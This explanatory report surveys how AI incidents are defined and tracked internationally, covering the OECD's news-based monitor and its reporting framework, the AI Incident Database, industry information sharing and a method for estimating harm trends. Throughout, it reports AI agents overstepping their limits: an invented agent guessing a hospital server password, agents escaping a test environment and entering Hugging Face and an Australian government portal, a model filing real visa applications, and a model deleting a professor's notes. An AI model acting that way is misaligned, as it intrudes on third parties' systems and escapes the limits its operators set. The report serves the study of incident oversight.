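# Who monitors AI incidents internationally: the OECD monitor, the G7 Hiroshima Code and national safety institutes

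## What is an AI incident, and who keeps track of them?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system harms someone or something or, on some definitions, comes close to doing so. Examples include a crash involving a self-driving car, a court filing that cites cases a chatbot made up, and a phone scam that uses a cloned voice. Several bodies now collect such events in the hope that understanding how one failure happened can prevent the next, but no single body is responsible for tracking them worldwide. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, identifies incidents from news reports. Companies describe their own procedures under a G7 code of conduct, government safety institutes test models, and a few laws require developers to report the most serious incidents to an authority.

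*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) described "AI incident" as an "emerging" term, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Without one, each collector records only what fits its own definition.

### Harm that happened and harm that nearly did

Perset and Aranda wrote their paper for the OECD, and its wording is the usual starting point. They define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of four kinds:

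- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" but has not done so.

The four kinds of harm are broad, and the paper's notes include psychological harm, damage to a person's reputation, disinformation and a company's financial losses. Harm can also occur before a system is on the market, for example when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on someone else's material. The definition does require that the harm has happened. Events that almost caused harm, known as near misses, count as hazards, as do general AI-related risks that could lead to incidents. The hazard category therefore covers both specific events, such as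 a robot arm stopping a centimetre from a worker's head, and much vaguer risks.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that editors curate by hand, defines incidents differently. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. The database therefore counts near harm as an incident, and it records public allegations without judging whether they are true. Its purpose, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), is to make similar incidents less likely to recur, and it held over 750 incidents in 2024.

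Atherton and McGregor count something as near harm only if a chain of events could readily have caused harm and something outside the system broke the chain. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because a built-in safeguard stopped it. Anything earlier than near harm is at most an "issue". A post by the AI Incident Database gives the example of doctored street signs that fool machine-learning software, a real weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

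Security specialists also use the term for a cyberattack on an AI system. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US standards agency, lists such attacks alongside harms that AI systems cause through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

### One intrusion under several definitions

In an invented case, a developer tests an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer by itself, by asking it to compile figures on hospital beds from a practice dataset. The dataset is incomplete, so the agent looks for the missing figures elsewhere. It guesses a weak password on a real hospital's server, logs in, reads a list of file names, finds nothing useful and leaves. It damages nothing and opens no patient's file, and the hospital never notices.

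Under the OECD's definition this is a hazard, because an agent that strays into hospital servers could plausibly disrupt one. It is probably not an incident, since none of the four harms has occurred. If the agent did open patients' files, that alone might breach a privacy law, and the event could then be an incident even though the server runs as well as before.

Under the AI Incident Database's definition, the original version is not a near harm, because nothing outside the agent stopped it. The same intrusion could qualify if a technician at the hospital had spotted the login and cut the connection just before the agent changed something. The agent's conduct is nearly identical in both versions, and the difference is how alert the technician was. The looser working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* covers any event that could have caused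 harm but did not, whether or not a technician intervened.

American security agencies give the clearest yes. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. It need not affect any outside party, and it can happen during development or evaluation. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the phrase to an executive order that tells federal agencies to use it.) The agencies define a near miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which is a step earlier than a near miss in the OECD's sense. However, if an attacker had planted a hidden instruction that sent the agent to the hospital,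 the agencies would regard the action as instructed and would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

The laws set higher bars, mostly tied to serious harm, and the hospital case would be unlikely to clear them.

All of this depends on someone outside the developer hearing about the intrusion. The OECD's monitor starts from news articles and the AI Incident Database from public documents. In the invented case, only the developer has any trace of what happened, so neither project can apply its definition unless the developer discloses the intrusion.

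### The jobs inside "monitoring"

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) uses "monitoring" for the systematic collection of data that lets an organisation detect an incident and understand its root causes, and limits the term to systems already in use. In everyday speech the word covers other tasks too, and it helps to separate them because a body may do one well and the others not at all.

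Someone first has to detect the event. Detecting the hospital intrusion means searching the agent's logs, and automatic searches miss things. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The signs may also be scattered among the developer, a cloud provider and the companies that build on the model.

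AI incidents can reasonably be classified in different ways. Some schemes sort them by cause (what the system was for, how it worked, why it failed) and others by the harm that followed. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, but its editors have not applied any of them to the full collection.

People easily confuse the duty to tell those affected with the duty to tell the authorities. NIST, NSA and CISA list three separate practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. The hospital needs to know at once so that it can change its password. A government office can wait a little longer, and the public needs an account that leaves out the password so that other intruders cannot use it.

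Investigating the causes of an incident requires a different level of access. Sidhu and colleagues point to records of what the agent did, what permissions it had, who approved the set-up and which safeguards the organisation had documented. Neither public collection can investigate causes in this way. The OECD states in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that it does not independently verify the information it takes from the press, and the AI Incident Database does not judge which account is correct.

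The last job is to share the lesson with others who run similar systems. This depends on all the earlier jobs, and a bare list entry ("agent entered hospital server") does little to help an engineer at another company who wants to know which control failed.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. It is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

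Information sharing is continuous and mostly voluntary. Developers, researchers and governments exchange what they know about weaknesses and threats before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. Reports usually go one way, from company to government, and usually because a law requires them. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering, and the developer's own staff lead it while the event unfolds. In the hospital case, sharing means warning engineers at rival firms that an agent that lacks data may look for it itself, reporting means notifying a regulator if the law covers the event, and response means shutting the agent down.

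The distinction is sound, and how near misses are handled matters a good deal. The Frontier Model Forum would leave them mainly to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad reporting duties would bury serious cases under trivial ones, and that firms will share less if doing so can trigger a legal obligation. Both worries are reasonable, but the Forum's members are among the firms that a wider duty would bind, and they prefer a closed channel. Under an agreement of March 2025, the six companies began by sharing with one another, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to include governments. In its slides for a NIST workshop that month, the Forum adds that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

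Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* calls for near-miss records in a common format that organisations and countries could compare. The Forum's point about volume is a good reason for a shorter form and a longer deadline, but a weaker one for keeping near misses among the companies.

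### The bodies involved

The OECD cannot compel companies to give it information. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) finds events in news coverage, and the OECD says it probably captures only a subset of all incidents and hazards. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, a 29-item format for describing an incident.

The G7 is a group of seven large industrial democracies. In 2023 it agreed the Hiroshima Code, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs the questionnaire in which those organisations explain how they apply the code. The questionnaire is now in its second version, according to the OECD post *Inside AI risk management*. The answers describe procedures rather than individual incidents.

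Safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced models. The British one is the AI Security Institute. The American one has changed its name more than once and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tests of AI agent products are voluntary, according to slides from NCCoE (2026), a NIST cybersecurity centre. Several institutes cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network").

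Only regulators can demand a report. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require incident reports, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. The United States has no federal law that does the same, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Australia's government has agreed to consider a mandatory scheme, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

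The main dates run as follows.

- January 2023: the OECD formalises its expert group on AI incidents.
- Late 2023: the G7 publishes the Hiroshima Code, and Britain opens its safety institute.
- 2024: the OECD publishes its definitions in May, and the EU adopts the AI Act.
- 2025: the OECD publishes its common reporting framework in February, and the Forum's members sign their sharing agreement in March. California's SB 53 follows, and in December the Network takes its present name.
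- May 2026: more than 400 people attend NIST's workshop on incident management.
- July 2026: OpenAI models escape a test environment and break into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- September 2026: the United States and China agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.
- 16 October 2026: NIST, NSA and CISA publish their voluntary practices.
- 9 November 2026: governments and seven companies back better incident reporting in an appeal from Paris, which, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted, came without a timetable or sanctions.

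### Why frontier models are a special case

Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and few organisations can build them. The Forum's pilot had six participants, and the list would still be short with the Chinese developers and Europe's Mistral added. A regulator could contact every firm on it directly, which a car-safety agency cannot do with every driver. But with so few firms, an anonymised report may still be easy to trace to its source, and a firm that expects to be identified has a reason to say less.

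The AI company also holds the evidence. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI found the breach in August, while reviewing 50 petabytes of its own data, and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. Hardly anyone else could have searched that data. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

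A failure can also happen before there is any product. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. Sidhu and colleagues define monitoring as starting at deployment, so it would not cover this case. The OECD's definitions also cover development, and its hazard category could include the case once a newspaper had written about it.

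Focusing on a handful of laboratories also risks missing incidents elsewhere. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) regard a June 2026 demonstration as more worrying than the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. When anyone can download and run a model, there may be no developer with logs of what it did.

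## How does the OECD find and count incidents in the news?

AIM is almost entirely automated. A news service supplies the articles, OpenAI language models classify which ones describe an AI incident or hazard, and another OpenAI model writes the entry that visitors read. The OECD has used this procedure since November 2024. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes no step in which a person checks an entry.

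### From article to entry

The articles come from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. It groups articles about the same occurrence into a cluster, called an event, and tags the cluster with topics. AIM takes only events with AI-related tags such as "machine learning", "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". Each event is a burst of news coverage, so a crash, the lawsuit that follows it and a minister's speech about the lawsuit could easily count as three events.

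About 1,000 AI events a day reach the first filter. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, checks Event Registry's summaries and discards events that seem unrelated to an incident or hazard. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the remaining summaries into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, following the OECD's definitions. Using the cheap model first makes sense when only a few events in a hundred end up in the database. However, events that GPT-4o mini wrongly discards never reach GPT-4o.

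A short summary can mislead, so the models next classify each article individually, using its text. AIM then gives the event the most common label among its articles, even if GPT-4o had assigned a different one based on the summary. If none of the articles describes an incident or hazard, AIM drops the event.

A third model, o3-mini, then writes a title and summary and fills in fields for the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the software picks based on each outlet's rank in its own country. The OECD does this to balance popular outlets against a fair geographical spread.

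In the last step, the software searches for duplicates. It turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compares embeddings by cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b, this is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when both point in the same direction and is lower when the texts have less in common. AIM retrieves the ten existing summaries closest to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it finds no match, AIM creates a new entry.

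### How three articles settle a label

In another version of the invented hospital intrusion, the hospital notices it and issues a statement, and three newspapers cover the story. Event Registry's summary mentions an AI agent and exposed patient data, so GPT-4o labels the event an incident.

The first newspaper reports that the agent saw a list of file names and that the hospital kept running. No harm has occurred according to that report, so the model labels the article a hazard. The second newspaper has rewritten the hospital's statement, and the model labels that article a hazard too. The third quotes a lawyer who says that the agent opened patients' records in breach of privacy law, so the model labels its article an incident. The vote is two to one for hazard, and AIM changes the event's label from incident to hazard.

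The lawyer may well be right, but the vote only reflects what most of the articles reported, and it gives an investigation the same weight as a rewritten press release. If a fourth newspaper sided with the lawyer, the vote would be tied, and the OECD's description includes no rule for ties. The outcome is also unclear when two articles are labelled "unrelated" and one is labelled an incident. "Unrelated" would be the most common label, but the OECD mentions dropping an event only when no article describes an incident or hazard.

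### Four days of coverage

AIM adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of media coverage and acknowledges that the pipeline is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. The models also write the summary and the other fields when AIM first publishes the entry. If investigators established three weeks later that the agent had opened the hospital's files, the first entry would presumably still be labelled a hazard, and the new articles might produce a second entry labelled an incident.

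The search for duplicates should catch some of these cases, but the monitor's public listing still contains duplicate entries and entries that merge stories with little in common. On 12 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two entries about smart glasses and cheating at the same tax accountants' exam in South Korea. On 1 December the OECD listed an entry that combined a British test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network, with real cyberattacks on the Canadian government. A separate entry for the same day covered only the Canadian attacks. In the combined entry, the monitor's model classified the British test as "realized harm", although the network was a simulation.

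The date on an entry can also mislead, because it reflects when the news coverage appeared rather than when the incident happened. One entry in the OECD's listing concerns the breach of an Australian government website in June, but it is dated 10 November 2026 because the Australian government had just announced an AI regulator in response.

### Which models, and how many entries a day

It is unclear whether GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini still do this work. The OECD's methodology already named them in September 2025, and they are old models by the standards of late 2026. The methodology has three categories (incident, hazard, unrelated), but the explanations that now accompany each entry also mention "Complementary Information", for updates on past incidents, and "Beneficial Use". The OECD has evidently revised the models' instructions since September 2025 without updating the methodology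 to match, and it may have replaced the models too.

The methodology also gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards AIM detects a day. It puts the number at "around 10", from about 1,000 events, in one passage and at an average of 30 in a note below it. The lower figure fits 2025, when the OECD counted an average of 324 reports a month, or about 11 a day. The higher figure fits late 2026, when AIM's total rose from about 18,935 on 12 November to about 19,533 on 2 December, or about 30 a day.

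That does not quite settle the matter, because both figures were already on the page in September 2025. Perhaps 30 was originally a count of events before the merging step. The total may also change without new events, because the OECD is still relabelling entries from before November 2024. Still, 30 is the better figure for anyone who needs a current one. The listing for 1 December alone has at least 17 entries.

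The OECD's methodology gives no accuracy scores for the language models. The OECD did publish scores for the system they replaced, a smaller classifier that Event Registry trained to judge whether a sentence described an AI incident involving two named things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot software. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, 89% of the sentences the classifier flagged were real incidents (its precision), and it found 90% of the real ones (its recall). But the test set held 245 incidents and only 94 other examples, so flagging everything would have given a precision of 72%. Incidents are a small minority of daily AI news, so false alarms have far more chances to occur there. However, Event Registry made the test harder by picking 94 examples that closely resembled incidents.

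That classifier was much worse at describing incidents than at finding them. It chose the right type of harm 57% of the time. The language models may do better, but there are no published scores to show this.

### What counts as an entry

AIM's total mixes incidents and hazards, and many of the hazards are opinions about the future. Of the first 17 entries for 1 December 2026, AIM labelled 11 as incidents and six as hazards. The six were:

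- a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that advanced AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values
- a warning from Denmark's central bank about cyber risks and market vulnerability
- a stress test by the credit-rating agency Fitch
- a British regulator's advice to banks about encryption
- a warning from Bangladesh's army about fake content on social media
- a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit

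All six entries are general risks rather than near misses, and the OECD's hazard category covers both. Other entries from the autumn of 2026 include a German start-up's funding round for military drone software, Norway's limits on new data centres and, in the OECD's listing for 29 September, Anthropic's warning about existential risk in the prospectus for its share offering.

The incidents vary just as much. AIM labelled Qantas's decision to cut 850 office jobs an incident on the grounds that AI had led to "a violation of labor rights through workforce reduction", although redundancies do not in themselves breach labour law. It also applied the label when Anthropic's Claude deleted a Chicago law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. When American parents sued Google over AI tools in schools, AIM labelled the case an incident, and the model's explanation cited "realized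 harm (or at least alleged harm)", although a court has yet to decide whether there was any harm.

Sometimes an entry contradicts itself. One entry covers a warning by the police commissioner of Hyderabad. According to its summary, hackers used AI agents in attacks that resulted in "significant financial fraud", but according to the explanation below it, the event is a hazard because no harm had occurred. This can happen because the label comes from a vote across the articles, while the summary is produced in a separate step.

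### The rise in reports

The OECD has used these entries to try to establish which AI risks the media cover more than they used to. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 thematic clusters and follows themes such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The monthly average rose from 92 reports in 2022 to 324 in 2025.

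The paper finds that some themes increase in coverage, some come and go, and others decline. These patterns describe each theme's share of total coverage, so reported harm may have gone up even in a "declining" theme. When the total grows three and a half times, a theme whose share has halved still has about 75% more reports than before.

The OECD also compares incidents with AI news in general. Next to the chart on the monitor's front page, it says that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". The share helps put the raw curve in context, but it doesn't measure how dangerous AI systems are. AI news includes product launches, share prices and data-centre deals, and more coverage of any of these lowers the share of incidents even if AI systems are harming more people.

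The AI Incident Database shows a similar rise. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that its incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. This is weak confirmation of the OECD's trend because the two collections draw largely on the same newspapers. Changes in reporters' interests can also affect the counts. In an analysis of its past coverage, the AI Incident Database found that stories about robots fell sharply after 2018, which it attributed to a change in journalists' focus, while stories about self-driving cars kept growing.

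In November 2026, AIM was adding 30 entries a day, or about 900 a month, nearly three times the average for 2025. The increase could be due to more harm, wider use of AI, greater press interest after the summer's intrusions, or the revised instructions to the models.

### Three quantities in one number

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, take AIM's rising curve as their example of what a raw count cannot show. They argue that any such count combines three things: how much people use AI systems in ways that could harm someone (exposure), how often harm follows from that use, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it. Put roughly,

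recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of a report

If the count triples, any one of three factors alone may have tripled: the amount of exposure to AI systems, the harm per exposure, or the chance that a harm is reported. Each calls for a different response. Harm per exposure depends on how safe the system is, but the chance of a report may rise simply because a newspaper hires an AI correspondent.

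The chance that an incident is reported depends on several steps. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and pass the record to a person who publishes it. The database then has to pick up the publication and classify it as fitting the definition. If incidents had a 70% chance of passing each of these six steps, only about 12% would reach the database. The chances also differ from case to case. Mengesha and colleagues expect a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user to reach the database easily. As a contrasting case, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

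Their remedy starts with a narrower monitoring question, which has four parts abbreviated as SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. It takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" They modelled it on how medical researchers frame clinical questions.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements, such as official crash filings, are the best evidence, followed by estimates combined from partial sources and then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or they cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate. News-based databases mainly provide a minimum, since the true number of harms cannot be lower than the number recorded.

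Two trends follow from the estimates, one for exposure and one for harm per exposure, and together they give one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

An escalating harm needs urgent attention. A mitigating harm suggests that safeguards are working and need monitoring, and a concentrating harm needs measures aimed at the smaller group still exposed. If either trend is too uncertain, the harm is labelled unclassifiable. The labels don't measure the size of a harm, so a mitigating harm can still be hurting more people every year.

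### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study is about conversations in which American users turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, and compared 2024 with 2025.

The researchers first searched the incident databases. AIM had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were duplicates or what the paper calls composite narratives, articles about the general problem rather than a particular case. Removing both left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but two of the 12 covered large numbers of users or chatbots, which raised the estimated number of harms for 2025 from a handful to between 10,014 and 110,025.

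For a better estimate, the team combined public figures on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the United States. They estimated that all chatbots together had about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that percentage to every chatbot over both years gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

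OpenAI had also published how often its models gave undesired answers in a test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The team read these results as a failure rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying these rates by exposure gives about 2.4 million conversations in which the chatbots failed in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the failure rate fell from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025. The trajectory is mitigating because the chatbots became safer per conversation, although the number of bad conversations still rose by more than a million.

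The team has only medium confidence in this. They assumed that the harm estimates could be off by a factor of two either way and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. They then ran a simulation that drew many values from those ranges. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating.

Even that may be generous, because the 0.15% is the same in both years, so the exposure trend reflects only the growth in users. The fall in the failure rate comes entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models, which the team extends to companies that have published nothing comparable. Character.AI, whose chatbots play personas and are popular with teenagers, may have improved less or not at all, and most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and suggest analysing teenagers and persona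 chatbots separately.

The case study still shows how little the raw count meant. Between the two years, AIM's matching entries grew almost tenfold, while the number of individual cases behind them rose from one to three and the estimated number of failed conversations less than doubled. Someone who saw only the first figure would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

The method fails where the harm is deliberate. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported, so there is no reliable figure for exposure. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could classify neither. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by treating the general population as exposed, although the relevant figure is the number of people the fraudsters targeted.

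AIM's figures are also hard to compare across years, because the OECD replaced the whole classification system in November 2024. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out when years are compared. But the system changed near the end of the first of their two years, so the bias was not constant. Relabelling the older entries should eventually fix this, but in December 2026 the methodology still described that work as under way.

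### AIM beside the AI Incident Database

Mengesha and colleagues compared AIM with the AI Incident Database in 2026. AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents. Most of the difference comes from how they gather material.

The AI Incident Database relies on people who send in articles and on editors who decide what counts as a distinct incident. It had received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors supplied 4,932. Most contributors submit what they happen to read, so the collection depends heavily on the reading habits of a small group. Some contributors use keyword alerts or translation tools to find articles they would otherwise miss.

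AIM takes in far more material, from a wider range of countries, but this also brings in the duplicates and general articles that turned up in the self-harm search. The four-day window probably causes many of the duplicates, because newspapers often return to an incident months or years later, when a lawsuit begins or a reporter writes about a wider trend. AIM is also awkward to check because users can download at most 100 search results at a time, so the team had to assemble its data in batches.

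Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a database's count is probably a reasonable minimum even if it includes some incidents twice, because so much AI harm goes unreported. That is surely true for self-harm conversations, which have 77 entries against an estimate of 4 million. The conclusion is less safe for rare events. If frontier models broke into a dozen outside systems in a year and each break-in generated several entries, AIM's count could exceed the real number while missing any break-in that never reached the press.

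### Searching for harm to workers

A database can also contain the relevant incidents but make them hard to find. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) tested whether a policymaker could use either collection to learn how AI affects workers in the United States.

Ledford found 600 American incidents in AIM from January 2023 to August 2024 that listed "workers" among the people affected, based on 6,744 news reports. AIM classified 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of its entries overall. In arts and entertainment, the share was 70%. Incidents involving workers also tended to cluster in that sector. Ledford warns that a tracker built on news reports may overrepresent it because some events, such as the Hollywood strikes, received very heavy coverage. A sector with famous employees can therefore get more entries even if AI does no more damage there than elsewhere.

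"Workers" was also the only labour-related term AIM offered, and it covered both people whose jobs AI had replaced and engineers under pressure to build AI systems. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded its 721 incidents and searched the articles for seven terms. Only six incidents matched "scheduling", though all of them concerned labour. "Compensation" matched 33, but only 11 concerned labour, because the word also appears in stories about consumer settlements. After reading the results, he classified 57 incidents as labour-related. He concluded that neither collection was detailed or reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers.

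Ledford's AIM data came from the older classifier, and in the OECD's own test about three in ten of the groups that classifier named as harmed were wrong. The newer models have not solved the problem. In December 2026 AIM listed "workers" and "women" as the groups affected by fake photographs that set off dating rumours about two South Korean actors. The "workers" label is defensible, since actors are workers and Ledford treated a performer's likeness as part of their labour, but someone researching warehouse automation would have to sort through many celebrity deepfakes.

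### The OECD's reply

The OECD concedes much of this. When it launched the monitor in 2023, it called incidents in the media "only the tip of the iceberg". On its topic page, *AI Incidents*, the OECD says it starts from the press because many other incidents never become public. The monitor's front page is labelled "Beta" and describes the tool as an "automated media discourse monitor", and the title of the trends paper refers to media reports. Read that way, AIM is the largest available record of what the world's press writes about AI harm.

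These caveats address the complaint that AIM misses events. They are a weaker answer to the complaints that it counts some events twice and includes others that few people would call hazards, such as a funding round or a rating agency's stress test. The OECD's warning that it does not verify the news covers only some of the errors, because others arise in its own pipeline even when the news reports are accurate. Outsiders could measure those errors if the OECD published accuracy scores for its current models and allowed full downloads, and it would need no new powers to do either.

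To supplement the news, the OECD is also developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and it wants to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. Rulings would help with cases like the parents' lawsuit against Google, which AIM labelled an incident before any court had ruled on the claims. But they would arrive years after the event, so they would suit a historical record better than a monitor that the OECD describes as working in real time.

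## What does the OECD's common reporting framework ask for, and is it used?

AIM's entries contain only what a language model can extract from a few news articles. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for people with direct knowledge of an incident, such as victims, engineers or regulators. Seven of its 29 items are mandatory. The framework has prompted work on technical standards, but there is no public evidence that any government uses it to collect incident reports, and AIM does not appear to accept such reports yet.

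Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, wanted countries to agree on a format before setting up their own reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be "costly and inefficient". The framework defines only the data that go into a report. It does not require anyone to report, and countries can design their own forms and decide how to respond.

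### From 88 criteria to 29

The OECD team started from four resources: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal on product recalls (which gathers notices from 47 jurisdictions) and AIM itself. From these they drew 88 possible criteria for describing an incident, a system or a product. The counts for each resource in the paper's annex add up to 168, so the team presumably merged many criteria that overlapped.

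They then narrowed the 88 candidate criteria to 29. Ten are "recurrent", meaning they appear in at least three of the four resources, and include the country, the sector and the people affected. The other 19 are "complementary", meaning they appear less often but the team considered them essential. These include details about the person submitting the report and figures for the harm. The team sorted both the candidates and the final criteria into eight dimensions.

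| Dimension | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (title, date, country and so on) | 14 | 9 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 |

The OECD cut the technical criteria most. It kept only four of the 25 candidates across the data and model dimensions, and all four are optional. This makes the form manageable for non-engineers, but a completed report may contain little about why a model failed.

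The selection is also less neutral than it looks from the numbers. Three of the four resources are the OECD's own, so a criterion could count as recurrent without appearing in anyone else's system. The team relied on its own judgement to choose the 19 complementary criteria, which make up two-thirds of the form.

### The seven mandatory items

A complete report needs only the following:

- a title
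- a description of the incident
- the AI system's link to the incident, with options such as direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error
- information about the submitter, including their role, email address, affiliation and relation to the incident
- supporting material, as text, links or uploaded files
- severity
- the type of harm, for example physical, psychological, reputational, economic or environmental

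The form has five severity levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Submitters can also choose "other". Because the scale includes hazards, submitters can report near misses. They must still enter a type of harm for a hazard, presumably the harm that could have occurred.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run or proposed by developers, security agencies and public databases. The OECD's format has seven required fields, while the form used by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has 18 to 20. If submitters fill in the optional items, the OECD's format covers more kinds of information than any of the other 11 systems.

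However, two of the mandatory items could deter people from reporting, and one is the submitter's details. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, according to Longpre and colleagues, and the OECD's is not one of them. An employee who has seen a model misbehave inside a laboratory may not want to give an email address and job title.

The requirement for supporting material is also a problem when a model has generated sexual images of children, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. The AI Incident Database was the only one of the 12 systems with guidance for this situation. A written description would satisfy the OECD's requirement, but someone who sees an upload button may not realise that.

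### Tracing one model across countries

The optional items include the name and version of the AI system, the organisation that developed or deployed it, the date and the country. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether the same model keeps failing in different places.

Suppose the agent from the invented hospital case also breaks into a clinic abroad. The hospital saw only a login from an unfamiliar address and a burst of machine-like activity, so it reports an "AI agent" and leaves the system's name blank. The clinic traced the activity to a developer and enters the company's name, but no version. The developer files a third report with the exact version but omits the countries. All three reports are valid, but a search for the version would find only the developer's, and an analyst who read all three could not be sure how many intrusions they described.

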